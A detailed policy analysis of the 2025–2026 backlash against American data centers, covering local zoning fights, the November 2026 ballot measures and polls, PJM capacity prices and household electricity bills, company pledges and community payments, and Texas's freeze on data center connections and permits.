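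The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes the claim that half of American data centers are late. It had itself warned of several delays, including one at an Oracle site delayed by a permit dispute, but it found other sites on schedule. It also correctly predicted that the computing supplier CoreWeave would forecast 1.7 gigawatts in operation by the end of 2026.

This evidence does not show how much opposition will matter later. Residents usually fight a proposal before it has its permits, and most data centers due in 2026 would have needed permits at least a year earlier. A cancellation in 2026 is therefore more likely to reduce capacity in 2028 than in 2026. Shortages can explain most of the present delays even if zoning fights later cause a larger share.

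### Peculiar, Missouri

Opponents won quickly in Peculiar, a small city south of Kansas City where Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data center called the Harper Road Technology Park. Residents formed a group named "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" and complained about the buildings' appearance, the noise, and the effect on their home values.

By June 2024 residents of Peculiar were putting pressure on the board of aldermen, the city's elected council. In August the board sent the proposal back to the planning commission. On October 3 the commission announced an ordinance that would remove data centers from the city's zoning rules entirely from October 17, leaving the developer no site to apply for anywhere in the city. This took the residents about four months and gained them more than a refusal of one application, which the developer could have revised and resubmitted.

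Local officials who support data centers can lose their seats. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In Matthews, North Carolina, a developer withdrew a project that would have paid for half the city's budget after the mayor warned that the vote against it would be unanimous. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) reports that the mayor put the messages he received at "999 to one against". He was sure that anyone who voted for the project would have lost their seat.

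A local vote against a data center does not always stop it. According to Fortune, residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began within weeks.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

In the November 2026 elections, Redbud Consulting, a polling and data firm, tracked 47 referendums on data centers in 44 municipalities across 12 states. Ohio had 21 of the referendums. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 referendums where officials had finished counting, according to the Associated Press.

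Other tallies differ mainly because they count different things. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 approvals and one result in favor of data centers, in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. These figures match the Associated Press's, although FOX 2 credits "Rosebud Consulting", presumably the same firm. Dividing the 44 approvals by all 47 referendums lowers the success rate from 98% to 94%, but this treats two unfinished counts as defeats.

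These places are not representative of the country, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized or a project is pending. A statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities. A majority of that size would not guarantee 21 wins out of 21 in randomly chosen cities. State preemption could also override these measures, as it did Denton's fracking ban within months of voters approving it.

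### Polls on living near a data center

Heatmap has polled Americans several times about having a data center near their home, so its polls are the best guide to how opinion has changed. Respondents were split roughly evenly in the summer of 2025. Seven in ten were opposed by June 2026 (Rogelberg, *Data center hate is snowballing*, 2026), and 75% were opposed by August (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

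Other polls have found opposition ranging from nearly half of respondents to about three-quarters. An Ipsos survey in late 2025 put it at nearly half, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026), while The Next Web cites a Gallup figure of 70%. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 66% opposed, including 45% strongly opposed, with majorities against in both parties and among independents. The Pew Research Center asked a milder question, and six in ten said they would not be comfortable with a new data center in their area. In the AP Voter Poll, about three-quarters of voters opposed one in their community, but only about a quarter called AI data centers crucial to their vote for Congress.

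The questions and samples differ too much to treat these results as a single trend. A person can be uncomfortable with a data center without opposing it, and the AP surveyed voters, who are not typical of all adults. But Heatmap's change of about 25 points in a year is too large to dismiss as wording or chance, and no other pollster found a majority in favor during 2026. Public sentiment so far supported the prediction of a backlash.

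### What people object to

Residents mostly complain about local effects such as electricity bills, wells running dry, the hum of servers and the loss of farmland. Politicians of both parties have taken up these complaints. In the first Data Center Watch study, Republicans tended to criticize tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats talked more about the environment. Republicans made up 55% of the officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts.

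Secrecy makes people angrier. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents discovered that state, county, city and utility officials had known about a huge proposed data center campus for a year. Emails released through a public records request confirmed this, and documents showing the project's extent emerged days before a rezoning vote. "The secrecy just drives people crazy," a neighbor told Levy. Developers often require officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, sometimes to conceal which company will use the building.

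In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) tried to measure such reasons on Reddit. They collected 798 posts and about 102,000 comments and used a language model to label each post as favoring data centers, opposing them or taking no position. The model's labels agreed fairly well with those of two people who had labeled 300 of the posts by hand, though less closely than the two people agreed with each other. About 31% of posts opposed data centers and 12% favored them, and the opposing posts attracted 8.5 times as many comments.

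The opposing posts fell into four groups:

| Main complaint | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|
| Use of water, electricity and other resources | 42.8% |
| Contested approvals and secrecy | 34.2% |
| Calls for a pause and other political opposition | 12.8% |
| Who profits and who pays | 8.2% |

The labeling rules contributed to this result. Koyama and colleagues told the model to label any post that raised concerns about water or electricity as opposed, so a resident who only worried about the supply counted as an opponent. News of a rejected data center also counted as opposition, even if the person posting it had no view. The model seems to have been bad at identifying supporters too, since the researchers kept only 12 of the 96 favorable posts when they sorted them by theme. Some of the posts were about Canada, and the data end in January 2026, before much of the change in the polls.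 The study is more useful as a list of common complaints than as a measure of how many people share each one.

It matters whether people object to AI itself or only to the data center. A developer can muffle generators or move to another site, but neither would satisfy someone who doesn't want AI to advance at all. None of the four Reddit groups centers on job losses or dangerous AI. The University of Virginia told respondents that the data center would support AI, and they were no more opposed than people in the other recent polls. That comparison is weak because the polls differ in other ways. Pollsters could test whether AI itself adds to opposition by telling half their respondents that a data center would run AI and the other half that it would store hospital records.

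Opposition appears to be spreading beyond the local effects of data centers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one. The figure would be more informative alongside the share for supporters, since few Americans of any opinion may live near one, but it does show that most opponents are not reacting to noise they can hear. Vila told Rogelberg that at the national level, people on both left and right now argue against AI as well as data centers. Data Center Watch found that residents in some towns organized in response to rumors of a data center, before any developer had filed plans. They could not yet have known how much water it would use or how loud it would be, so they must have already had other reasons to oppose it. Developers will find it harder to win such people over by redesigning the project.

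## Electricity bills, and whether paying communities buys consent

A data center can raise electricity bills for households hundreds of miles away, while its noise reaches only people nearby. By October 2026, half of American adults thought data centers were bad for household energy costs, up from 38% earlier in the year, according to Pew figures in Business Today's *'MAKE DEALS, and get them built'*. Whether they are right depends on the region and the period.

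### How a data center changes other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers the electricity it uses, the power plants kept ready for the hours of highest demand, and the wires. A data center can raise all three costs. Its demand makes more expensive plants run more often, and in a wholesale market the most expensive plant running in a given hour usually sets the price for all the others. It also adds to the capacity that must be kept ready, and it may need new high-voltage lines, whose cost regulators often divide among all the customers in a region.

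Maryland is an example of the last problem. Its grid operator, PJM Interconnection, runs the grid and electricity markets for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The state's Office of People's Counsel, which represents utility customers, says PJM's rules charge Marylanders for $2 billion of transmission projects that data centers made necessary. That will add about $1.6 billion to their bills over ten years, according to Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. David Lapp, who heads the office, said hardly any of the data centers were in Maryland. But new lines are probably not the largest cost. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), written partly at a national laboratory, ranks grid reinforcement below wholesale prices.

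A data center can also lower bills, because much of the cost of running a grid is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on wires, staff and existing plants, and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. If a data center buys another 2 billion at the same rate and needs no new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $100 million a year to serve it, the figure is 9.2 cents, and existing customers still gain. They lose only if the extra spending exceeds $200 million a year.

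### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, and it sets the payment by auction. The price is in dollars per megawatt per day. A household responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, or 0.003 megawatts, therefore pays 0.003 × 365 × the price over a year:

| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost for 3 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $32 |
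| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $356 |

The prices come from Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, and a PJM announcement (2026) confirms the last two. The latest auction, in July 2026, set the price for 2028/29, so it will not affect bills until June 2028.

The jump in 2025 comes to about $22 a month for this household, close to the increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month that New Jersey's utility board reported in June 2025. The board called capacity prices the main cause. Lapp puts the added charge in Maryland at $10 to $20 a month or more, though the basis for his estimate is unclear. The effect on bills varies because some utilities own plants or buy capacity in advance, which shields their customers from the auction price. The auction can also set a higher price where the local grid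 is congested. Around Baltimore, the 2025/26 price was $466.35 per megawatt-day, or about $511 a year for 3 kilowatts.

A modest amount of new demand can have such a large effect because every plant receives the same price. Suppose a region buys 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $50 per megawatt per day, for a total of $5 million a day. Data centers then need another 5,000 megawatts, and the shortage doubles the price to $100. The data centers pay the full market price for their own capacity, $500,000 a day, but everyone else's cost for the same capacity as before still doubles to $10 million a day.

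Monitoring Analytics, the firm that independently monitors PJM's markets, attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, or 46%, to data centers, according to Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*. Its preliminary figure for the July 2026 auction alone was $6.3 billion out of $16.4 billion, as Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. The firm's head, Joseph Bowring, has a position in the dispute, since he has argued for a separate auction for data centers. The totals overstate what customers pay because they value all capacity at the auction price.

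Slow power plant construction is also part of the problem. The July auction attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, and PJM ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. The price would have reached $554.72, or about $607 a year for the example household, if PJM had not agreed on a cap with state governors and federal regulators. While the price is at the cap, more data centers cannot raise it, but they do worsen the shortage.

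PJM wants to fill the gap with a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts, which Energy News Beat estimates could cost up to $1.38 billion a year. In September 2026 federal regulators suspended the plan for five months, largely because it might have charged households for the growth of data centers. PJM filed a revised version in October that bases each area's share on the growth of its large users. States would still have to protect households within each area, and PJM says the plan's success depends on their doing so, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

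Households may also be paying for data centers that nobody will build, because the auctions count forecast demand. In the summer of 2026, Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, cut its forecast of highly probable data centers by 11,000 megawatts, about as much as all of Maryland uses at its peak. In November, consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states asked federal regulators to postpone the auction due to begin on December 9. PJM opposed the delay, arguing that buying less capacity would endanger reliability and that the cap would keep costs from rising above their current level. The market monitor warned that forecast data centers could add another $5–10 billion to the cost of that auction.

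### Studies that found lower prices

Researchers who compare states have mostly found the opposite of what PJM's customers experienced. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, inflation-adjusted retail prices between 2019 and 2024 generally fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest, in some cases by more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and often rose where use declined. The laboratory's explanation is that most of the growth in costs came from maintenance, which utilities must pay for however much electricity they sell, so higher sales spread the cost over more kilowatt-hours. Commercial customers benefited most.

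That comparison doesn't show that data centers lowered prices, because companies may have chosen states where power was already cheap. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, raised this objection, according to the American Public Power Association. The institute instead relies on *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), which addresses the objection with the same general method that Caprettini and Voth used for threshing machines.

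The study covers 2015 to 2024 and finds that each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. Capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024, and the study estimates that this lowered prices by 6%. That is roughly sixteen times 0.4%, but if the effect compounds with each 10% of growth, the reduction is closer to 4%. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

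Other work is less reassuring. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the consultancy E3, notes that PJM was an exception to Berkeley Lab's findings. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that rates rose slightly on average after a county got its first data center, though only for some counties.

The studies and the market monitor disagree less than they seem, because they cover different periods. The data showing falling prices run only through 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity, whereas PJM's high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025. Until then, a new data center could help pay for existing equipment, but now that PJM is short of capacity, another one raises the price of everyone's supply. Even there, residents who blame data centers for the whole increase in their bills overstate the effect, since the monitor estimates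 that data centers account for less than half of capacity charges.

### Georgia's utility regulators

A town in PJM's territory cannot protect its residents from high capacity prices by refusing a data center, because the same data center may raise those prices just as much if it is built elsewhere in the region. Residents who are angry about bills therefore have more reason to turn to state officials. In Georgia, which is outside PJM, voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which sets the rates of Georgia Power, the state's main electric utility. The commission also decides which power plants the utility may build, so it can block new power supply for data centers.

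In November 2025 Georgia's voters replaced two Republican commissioners with Democrats, each of whom won by more than 20 points. No Democrat had won a statewide election for state office there in nearly two decades, according to Mother Jones. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, said affordability was the voters' main concern, with data centers a very close second. They worried about water, land and taxes as well as electricity.

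Georgians had already had a series of rate increases, and much of the increase came from fuel costs and the two Vogtle reactors, which opened seven years late. Data centers could plausibly raise rates in the future, but they were not the main cause of those increases. The vote was also unusual because few other statewide contests were on the ballot and city elections in Atlanta brought out many Democrats. The result is better evidence that electricity bills can lead voters to remove regulators than that most Georgians wanted to stop the buildout.

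The result did not immediately change the commission's decisions. Republicans still held three seats, and in December 2025, before the winners took office, the commission approved nearly 10,000 megawatts of new supply for Georgia Power, mostly for data centers. But regulators elsewhere could see that approving a rate increase had become riskier, and charging data centers more is an easier way to reduce that risk than refusing to supply them.

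### Tariffs and pledges

The strongest of these charges are in tariffs, the schedules of prices and conditions that regulators approve for each class of customer. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one for new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio. It requires large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Some of the withdrawn projects might have been dropped anyway, but developers without customers have a reason to withdraw once they must pay to reserve power.

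In Maryland, the Office of People's Counsel has asked for stricter terms than the utilities proposed. Data centers would pay in advance for studies and grid upgrades, put up collateral in case they leave, and reduce their use in emergencies. They would also have to bring new generating capacity. The capacity requirement does the most to address high auction prices, because a data center can pay for every wire it uses and still drive up the auction price of capacity from existing power plants. Such requirements could also make compute more expensive, as Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* points out, and lengthen construction times.

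Most of the promises companies made in 2026 are less binding. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to pay for the additional generation and infrastructure that their data centers need, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Urges Data Center Companies To Pay Communities A ‘Dividend’*. The White House said that more than 200 utilities, states, cooperatives and developers had joined by late July. A pledge becomes enforceable only if a regulator writes it into a tariff or a utility writes it into a contract, and by itself it gives households no right to a refund if their bills go up. Congress did little to help. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the only bill on AI's electricity costs that Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms "relatively toothless".

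Anthropic had gone further in February, promising to cover any electricity price increases its operations cause, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. In principle, that promise covers higher prices in capacity auctions as well as the cost of wires. But someone would have to decide how much of an increase Anthropic caused, and experts do not yet agree on how much data centers as a whole have raised prices.

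OpenAI published its own framework, *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, on November 5, 2026, two days after the midterms. The company told Bloomberg that it had worked on the plan for months and had scheduled the announcement before it knew the election results (Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*). OpenAI promises to pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure behind it, and to give financial guarantees before a utility starts spending heavily on its behalf. It also says it will publish each site's construction plans and water and electricity use, and commission independent noise studies.

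The framework applies only to future data centers that OpenAI both owns and operates, which leaves out sites where it rents compute from another company. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises to avoid nondisclosure agreements with public officials but allows narrower protection for security details, trade secrets and competitively sensitive information. Much of what residents want to know could count as competitively sensitive. OpenAI also asks federal, state and local governments to turn similar promises into law, which would bind its competitors too, including any that would prefer to build more cheaply.

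OpenAI has already made a more definite commitment at one site, a planned data center in Effingham County. Its agreement with Georgia Power lets the utility cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, such as during a heat wave, even if OpenAI's priorities have changed by then.

### Payments to the neighbors

A data center that adds nothing to anyone's bill still brings noise and takes up land. On October 21, 2026, President Trump suggested in a post that companies pay the surrounding community, or individuals in it, a "dividend". He wrote that unpopular data centers had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says companies should pay ‘dividend’ to communities*. He did not set an amount or propose a legal requirement. He also described large data centers as "mandated by me" to generate their own electricity,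 but did not identify a law or order requiring it.

NorthPoint Development offered $10,000 to each eligible household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where it wants to build a group of data centers called Project Hazelnut, according to The Western Journal's *'Pay the Community'*. The full package was worth $165 million, including $7 million a year for the township over 15 years. At the July 2026 auction price, a household that uses 3 kilowatts at peak would pay about $324 a year more for capacity than it did in 2024/25, so the grant would cover the increase for about 31 years. Yet residents won a court order that stopped construction, and the township adopted a moratorium. "I call it a bribe," said Ed Negra, a retiree who lives above the site. Higher electricity bills alone cannot explain why people would refuse such an offer.

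The terms may have made the offer look worse. Households would receive the money only after the first building was ready for use, which NorthPoint expected in late 2027, so opponents would be paid only if they failed to stop the project. This condition protects the developer from paying for a project it never builds, but it also makes the grant look like a reward for dropping opposition.

Money for public services also failed to win consent in Frederick County, Maryland. On September 1, 2026, the county announced a proposed $110 million agreement with the developer Catellus. It included $30 million to renovate a school, $40 million toward a community center and $1 million for a fire engine. After an outcry, the county executive rejected the agreement on September 14 and extended the county's moratorium until July 2027.

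Saline Township in Michigan, by contrast, took payment and let a $16 billion data center go ahead, though hardly as Trump described. The township's board refused to rezone the land in September 2025, and the developer and landowners sued. The township settled the next month and accepted about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. The lawsuit probably did more than the money to change the board's position, since a small township could not easily afford to lose in court.

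OpenAI gives a more favorable account of its own sites. It says residents helped design a $4.8 million grant to provide free school meals to all 14,000 students in Effingham County. It also says families in Pike County, Ohio, asked for the childcare that OpenAI and SB Energy will support with $6 million. Both grants may be good uses of money, but OpenAI has not shown that either turned an opponent into a supporter.

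Wind farms have a longer history of such payments, with mixed results. Warren and McFadyen (2010), in *Does Community Ownership Affect Public Attitudes to Wind Energy?*, compared residents of Gigha, a Scottish island whose community owns its turbines, with people on the nearby Kintyre peninsula, where companies own them. The islanders were more positive. But ownership gave them control as well as income, and a community that chose to buy turbines presumably liked the idea from the start.

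Denmark tried to spread the benefits of new wind farms with a law that for years required developers to offer neighbors shares and to compensate homeowners for lost property value. *Distributive Fairness and Local Acceptance of Wind Turbines* (Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen, 2020) found that these schemes did little to increase acceptance, and that some residents saw them as bribery. A share offer is also worth little to neighbors who can't afford the shares.

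People seem to care how officials and developers reach a decision as well as what they offer. Hoen and colleagues (2019), in *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*, surveyed 1,705 people living near wind turbines and found more positive attitudes among those who thought the planning process had been fair. The survey cannot establish which came first, because people who like a wind farm may remember the process more kindly. Still, the result fits the anger in Hermantown, where negotiations were kept secret for a year and a later payment would not have made up for that.

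The clearest evidence that paying communities can backfire comes from nuclear waste. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a waste repository in their community. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the offer included a yearly payment. The usual explanation is that many people had agreed out of civic duty, and the payment made the decision seem like a transaction instead. Few Americans think they have a duty to host a data center, so offering them money might reduce support less.

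Companies can afford to offer more. A developer that has borrowed $5 billion at 8% pays $400 million in interest during a year's delay, more than twice the value of the Hazle package. But larger payments may do little to persuade people who object to being paid at all. When the Swiss researchers raised their offer to those who had refused, only one person accepted.

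## Texas in 2026: a state that courted data centers and then froze them

For about a decade, Texas attracted data centers with tax breaks, cheap land and light regulation. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state the epicenter of AI development. In August 2026 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's main power grid, and three months later he lost the governorship to a Democrat who had promised to go further. The property company JLL expects Texas to become the world's largest data center market by 2030, according to the Associated Press, so a lasting freeze there would matter more to the buildout than one almost anywhere else.

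### How Abbott changed course

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. In late 2024, large users were requesting about 63 gigawatts of new connections, according to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. By August 2026, they were requesting more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for about nine-tenths of the requested capacity, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers are unlikely to build most of it, but ERCOT has to work out which requests are serious.

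Data centers were also a political problem for Abbott among his own voters. Nearly 60% of the data centers planned or under construction in Texas were in state House districts that had voted for Donald Trump, according to a Texas Tribune analysis cited in KSAT's *Abbott recommends sweeping data center regulation, including eliminating sales tax exemption* (2026). In a June 2026 University of Texas poll, 56% of respondents opposed data centers in their communities and 29% supported them.

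That month Abbott asked the legislature to repeal the industry's sales tax exemption and make data centers pay for their own grid connections. In July he said the state should keep data centers out of rural neighborhoods. The same month, his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium until the legislature passed statewide rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act*. Abbott had begun to change his position before her challenge, though it may have hurried him.

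On August 3 Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any could go ahead. The audit was to cover tax breaks, electricity, water, noise and ownership. On September 21 he extended the freeze by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and stormwater permits, to halt all data center permits until the audit was complete.

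### What the freeze stopped

ERCOT had planned to study the first large group of projects together, in a process called Batch Zero. It was going to tell developers in August 2026 how it had classified their projects and publish a plan for the necessary power lines in fall 2027. Developers seeking connections expected most of their projects to be running by 2030, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). After Abbott's order, ERCOT withheld the classifications and stopped the studies.

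The order probably caused only a modest delay. ERCOT had always planned to check developers' claims while the studies continued. As Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains, the order instead paused the studies until the checks were done. ERCOT planned to report its findings on December 10 and discuss them with the utility regulator a week later. If the studies resumed then, the order would have delayed them by about four and a half months. That is not long for a project due in 2030, but it could be serious for a developer whose loan or customer contract depended on an earlier date.

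The August order also had large gaps. It did not cover data centers that already had approval to connect and were under construction, sites outside ERCOT's territory, or sites that generated their own power, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). A developer could avoid the freeze by building its own gas plant. The September order narrowed that gap, because a gas plant needs an air permit.

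The environmental agency didn't fully carry out the September order. On October 19 two advocacy groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, published a list of 35 steps the agency had taken on data center projects since receiving the order. According to Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026), the agency had sped up an application or assigned engineers to it in 14 cases, and in 11 it had approved stormwater coverage, which lets a builder start clearing land. The other ten were certified emissions estimates and public notices. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause stopped the agency from approving permits but not from processing them.

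Public Citizen separately counted at least 16 permits issued after the order, according to Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026). The agency denied issuing any, but two days later it said it had suspended permits and shut down its automated filing system, which had been approving stormwater notices without anyone checking whether they were for data centers. Public Citizen counted at least 17 suspended authorizations. A FracTracker researcher estimated that they covered 5.2 square miles and thought work on some sites might have continued anyway, according to Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026).

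The permit part of the freeze lasted about eight weeks and ended soon after the election. In mid-November, Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities, and the agency resumed normal permit reviews, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT had not yet published its findings. A developer with its own gas plant could again proceed without waiting for the grid.

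### How far data centers decided the elections

Hinojosa's victory on November 3 came as Democrats won widely across the country. The party won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and gained six governorships for a total of 30, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Texans also elected a Democratic US senator, attorney general and agriculture commissioner. Because the swing was so wide, it is hard to attribute Hinojosa's victory to any single issue.

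Pollsters got very different answers when they asked how much data centers mattered. In the AP Voter Poll, a quarter of voters called them crucial, well below the shares who said much the same about corruption or the cost of living. A Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election found that 42% of registered voters considered limits on data center construction very important or their most important issue, according to CNA. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

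Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in the questions. "Crucial" is a stricter test than "very important", and NBC's question covered AI as well as data centers, so it would include voters who worried about losing a job to AI but had no opinion about zoning. The AP's result is the most useful of the three for judging what decided the election because it allows a comparison with other issues, and data centers ranked well behind the leading ones. But some voters who named the cost of living were presumably thinking of their electricity bills, which many of them blamed on data centers.

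Abbott and Hinojosa both offered to restrict data centers, so the issue could help Hinojosa only among people who trusted her more to do it. She called his pause one "in name only", according to FOX 4's *'People are big mad in Texas'*, and the news that his agency was still issuing permits came out two weeks before the vote. Clayton Tucker, the new agriculture commissioner, said his pledge to fight data centers had been critical to his victory because ranchers everywhere were worried about water. But winning candidates have a reason to credit their own platforms. Comparing the swing in rural counties with proposed data centers to the swing in similar counties without them would provide better evidence.

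The governors' races give some reason to doubt that calling for a moratorium helped candidates win. Before the vote, Data Center Watch found that 43% of 74 candidates for governor, or about 32, supported a moratorium or ban, according to Infobae. Afterward it counted 12 supporters among the 34 winners whose races the AP had called. If the two counts used the same definition, 35% of those winners were supporters, compared with about half of the other 40 candidates. Some of the losing candidates may have run in states their party had little hope of winning, and others changed position during the campaign, so the difference does not show that the pledge hurt anyone.

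Data centers probably added to the Democrats' gains, mainly as part of a broader complaint about prices, but the national result doesn't seem to have depended on them. They may have mattered more in Texas, where Hinojosa made them a main theme of her campaign.

### The other governors, and the fall in share prices

Politicians may act on the issue whether or not it decided their elections. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning governors supported stronger regulation or restrictions. David Crowley, the Democrat elected in Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him over it. He then backed a moratorium and the repeal of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. After the election he told the AP that he was still discussing what to propose, and the options included requiring community support for each project. Amy Acton, the governor-elect of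 Ohio, promised to block any data center that did not meet certain standards. A community-support requirement and Acton's standards would both still allow data centers that met the conditions.

Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, and reports disagree about the cause. *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026), from the small political website Freedom Bunker, attributes the drop to fear of moratoria and says the Nasdaq was down more than 5% by midday. The AP reported that the Nasdaq fell to 11% below its all-time high and attributed the drop to worries that higher borrowing costs would slow data center construction. Morgan Stanley told clients that Hinojosa's win was the most important election result for data center development, but that doesn't show that her victory moved the market two days later.

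Freedom Bunker also reports a 12% drop in an index of neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out computing capacity for AI. Either explanation would account for the drop, because neoclouds need new sites and borrow heavily to build them. The two causes may be connected, since lenders could charge more for a data center that a state might not let open. Prices later in November don't help separate the two causes, because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in value after its chief executive resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

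### What Hinojosa can do

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She has promised a moratorium on new approvals, an end to the industry's tax breaks, and a say for communities in whether data centers come. An environmental policy expert quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) says the moratorium is largely within her authority, because Abbott imposed his pause by executive action and she could extend it the same way. The other two promises will probably need new laws, and Republicans still control the state Senate.

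She will also depend on officials Abbott appointed. Members of the environmental and utility commissions serve six-year terms, and her first appointment to the environmental commission may come as late as September 2027. The permits issued in October show that a governor's letter does not always stop an agency, even when the governor chose its leaders. A Texas governor therefore has less power to block a project than a board that votes on each one.

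Hinojosa's moratorium would not apply to projects that already have approval. She told Fox News she did not think she could stop them, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Michael Webber, an energy expert at the University of Texas, expects everything now under construction to continue and thinks cancelling existing tax deals could be illegal.

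Hinojosa says the moratorium will last until lawmakers pass protections. The legislature meets for 140 days from January 12, and its next regular session after that is in 2029, though the governor can call a special one. A deadlock could prolong the freeze, much as California's nuclear moratorium has lasted because the federal government never met its condition. Hinojosa also has to decide which laws are good enough. Her list includes union labor and an end to nondisclosure agreements, and a Republican Senate may resist the union labor provision.

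### The Senate's bills

A deadlock looks less likely because Republican senators have already filed their own bills. Senator Charles Perry, who chairs the committee on water and agriculture, introduced Senate Bill 338 in November with 15 joint authors, only one of them a Democrat. Together, these 16 senators make up a majority of the 31-member Senate.

According to The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026), the bill would require new data centers to recirculate their cooling water in closed loops, use a cooling method at least as efficient, or draw on sources such as seawater. Evaporative cooling uses about 3.8 times as much water as closed loops, according to the state's utility regulator. Developers would have to disclose how much water they expected to need, and operators would report how much they used each year.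 Only 155 of 377 data centers had answered a state water survey by the deadline.

The bill would also let the utility regulator set statewide standards for noise, light and distance from neighbors. A data center that broke the rules could lose its grid connection, some state approvals and its local property tax breaks. The bill would cap those tax breaks at half of the site's market value. It would cover data centers of at least 100,000 square feet and let regulators halt construction for violations, according to Kirkpatrick's *Bi-Partisan Bill To Regulate Data Centers Introduced In Austin*. If it passes, it will take effect on September 1, 2027.

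Perry's summary of the bill mentions no power for counties to refuse a data center. At a hearing he held in September, county officials said residents were demanding protection that Texas law gave counties almost no power to provide (Mondaq, *Texas Senate Scrutinizes Data Center Water Usage*, 2026). A separate Democratic bill addresses county authority. Its passage or failure will show whether the state is willing to share its power to block data centers with counties or only to set conditions itself.

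The parties agree even more on taxes. On the day a Republican filed a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption, 23 senators signed it. Legislators originally expected the exemption to cost $14.6 million over two years, but the state now projects $3.3 billion for 2028–29. Without the exemption, a developer would pay $62.5 million in tax on $1 billion of equipment.

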